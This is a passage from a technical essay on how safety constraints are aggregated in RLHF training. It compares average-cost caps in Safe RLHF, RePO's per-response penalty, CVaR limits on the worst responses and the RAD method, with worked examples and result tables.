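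Another problem with averaging each group's reward over the same prompts, as MaxMin-RLHF does, is that the objective counts each group's ratings of answers that only the other group will read. Suppose the model can tell from a conversation which group the user belongs to, and the groups ask equally many questions. It could give every user their favourite response, worth 9 to them and 1 to the other group. Each group's average over all prompts would still be only 5, the same as if the model had chosen between the two responses at random. The objective therefore doesn't reward the model for learning which group it is talking to. A developer who knows which group asked each question can fix this by averaging each group's reward over its own questions.

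### Caps on average harm

Safety limits raise the same question of what the rule should apply to. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative one.

They first state the goal as maximising the average reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. But it is hard for reinforcement learning to guarantee this for every possible response, so they limit the average instead:

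maximise E[r] subject to E[c] + d ≤ 0,

where d lets the developer tighten the limit. In training, the model maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is too high and falls when it is below the limit. So at any given moment, the model is again maximising a weighted sum.

When scores are averaged, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though half its responses are unsafe.

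Some later work keeps the cap on the average but enforces it differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model is likely to satisfy the cap. This protects against a misleading sample but not against safety compensation, because with enough data the developer could be almost certain that Peng and colleagues' half-unsafe model meets the cap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates text.

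### Limits on every response

Peng and colleagues return to the stricter goal that Dai and colleagues had set aside. Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), penalises

E[max(c, 0)].

A response with a cost of 5 adds 5 to the total, and a safe response adds nothing, whether its cost is −1 or −10, so safe responses can't cancel out harmful ones. Peng and colleagues describe this as a constraint on every prompt, but it is stricter than a cap on each prompt's average cost, under which nine safe answers to a question could offset one harmful answer.

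During training, RePO sorts each batch of responses by whether they are safe. It uses every response to teach the model about helpfulness, and also uses the unsafe ones to teach it about harm. The weight on harm rises whenever there are violations, up to a maximum, and never falls.

The clearest test started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with an average cap didn't make it any safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. Peng and colleagues also compared trained models on a standard set of test prompts:

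| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe responses | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is well below the limit on average, yet almost a quarter of its responses are unsafe. RePO did better on safety without lowering either model's helpfulness score.

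Peng and colleagues attribute RePO's advantage to ignoring negative costs, but the penalty's strength may also have contributed. RePO achieved a lower average cost than Safe RLHF, even though it doesn't reward making a safe answer safer. Since its weight on harm never falls, it may have penalized harm more heavily than Safe RLHF did.

The safety rates in the table also come from the cost model that RePO used in training. On other prompts, GPT-4 judged only 72% of the RePO-trained Alpaca model's responses safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF. RePO still ranks higher, but how well a limit on every response works depends on how accurately the model measures cost.

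### Limits on the worst responses

RePO's penalty rises in a straight line above the limit, so one response with a cost of 100 counts the same as 20 responses with a cost of 5. A developer who is more worried about rare disasters can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst responses, such as the worst 10%.

The table compares three policies on the three measures. Lower is better in each column.

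| Policy | Average cost | Average of max(c, 0) | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always −1 | −1 | **0** | **−1** |
| −10 or 5, equally likely | **−2.5** | 2.5 | 5 |
| −3 in 99% of responses, 100 in 1% | −1.97 | 1 | 7.3 |

The only policy with no harmful responses comes last when policies are ranked by average cost. RePO's measure ranks it first and the policy with frequent moderate harm last, while CVaR ranks the policy with rare severe harm last.

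CVaR weights each response by how its cost ranks among all the others, so it is neither ESR nor SER. Buchak's theory similarly weights an outcome by the probability of doing at least that well. CVaR is one of the spectral risk measures, which sort the costs and give more weight to the higher ones.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) want to meet a stronger condition, that the trained model's costs are stochastically smaller than a reference model's. This means the trained model is no more likely to exceed any given level of harm. If we sorted equal numbers of responses from each model by cost, the trained model's response at each position would have no higher cost than the reference model's. Such a model would do at least as well as the reference on every spectral risk measure.

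This condition is hard to train for directly, so the RAD method uses an approximation. It compares the two sorted lists, adds up the improvements wherever the trained model has a lower cost, and requires the total to reach a chosen minimum. The total leaves out the positions where the trained model is worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0. A model that always has a cost of −1 scores 1, while a model that is equally likely to have a cost of −10 or 5 scores 5, because the harm from the responses that cost 5 isn't subtracted. An average cap would subtract that harm, so RAD's requirement is more lenient.

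Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a high score alone doesn't certify that the trained model's costs are stochastically smaller. They also propose giving more weight to the worst responses, which makes the problem less serious. If all the weight is on the worst 10%, the model with costs of −10 and 5 gets a score of 0, and the steady one still gets 1. They suggest choosing the weights to suit the use, with almost no tolerance for harmful outputs in medicine and more in a general assistant.

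In their experiments, RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF on test prompts similar to its training data, and it also did better on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. They describe RAD's helpfulness as competitive with Safe RLHF's.
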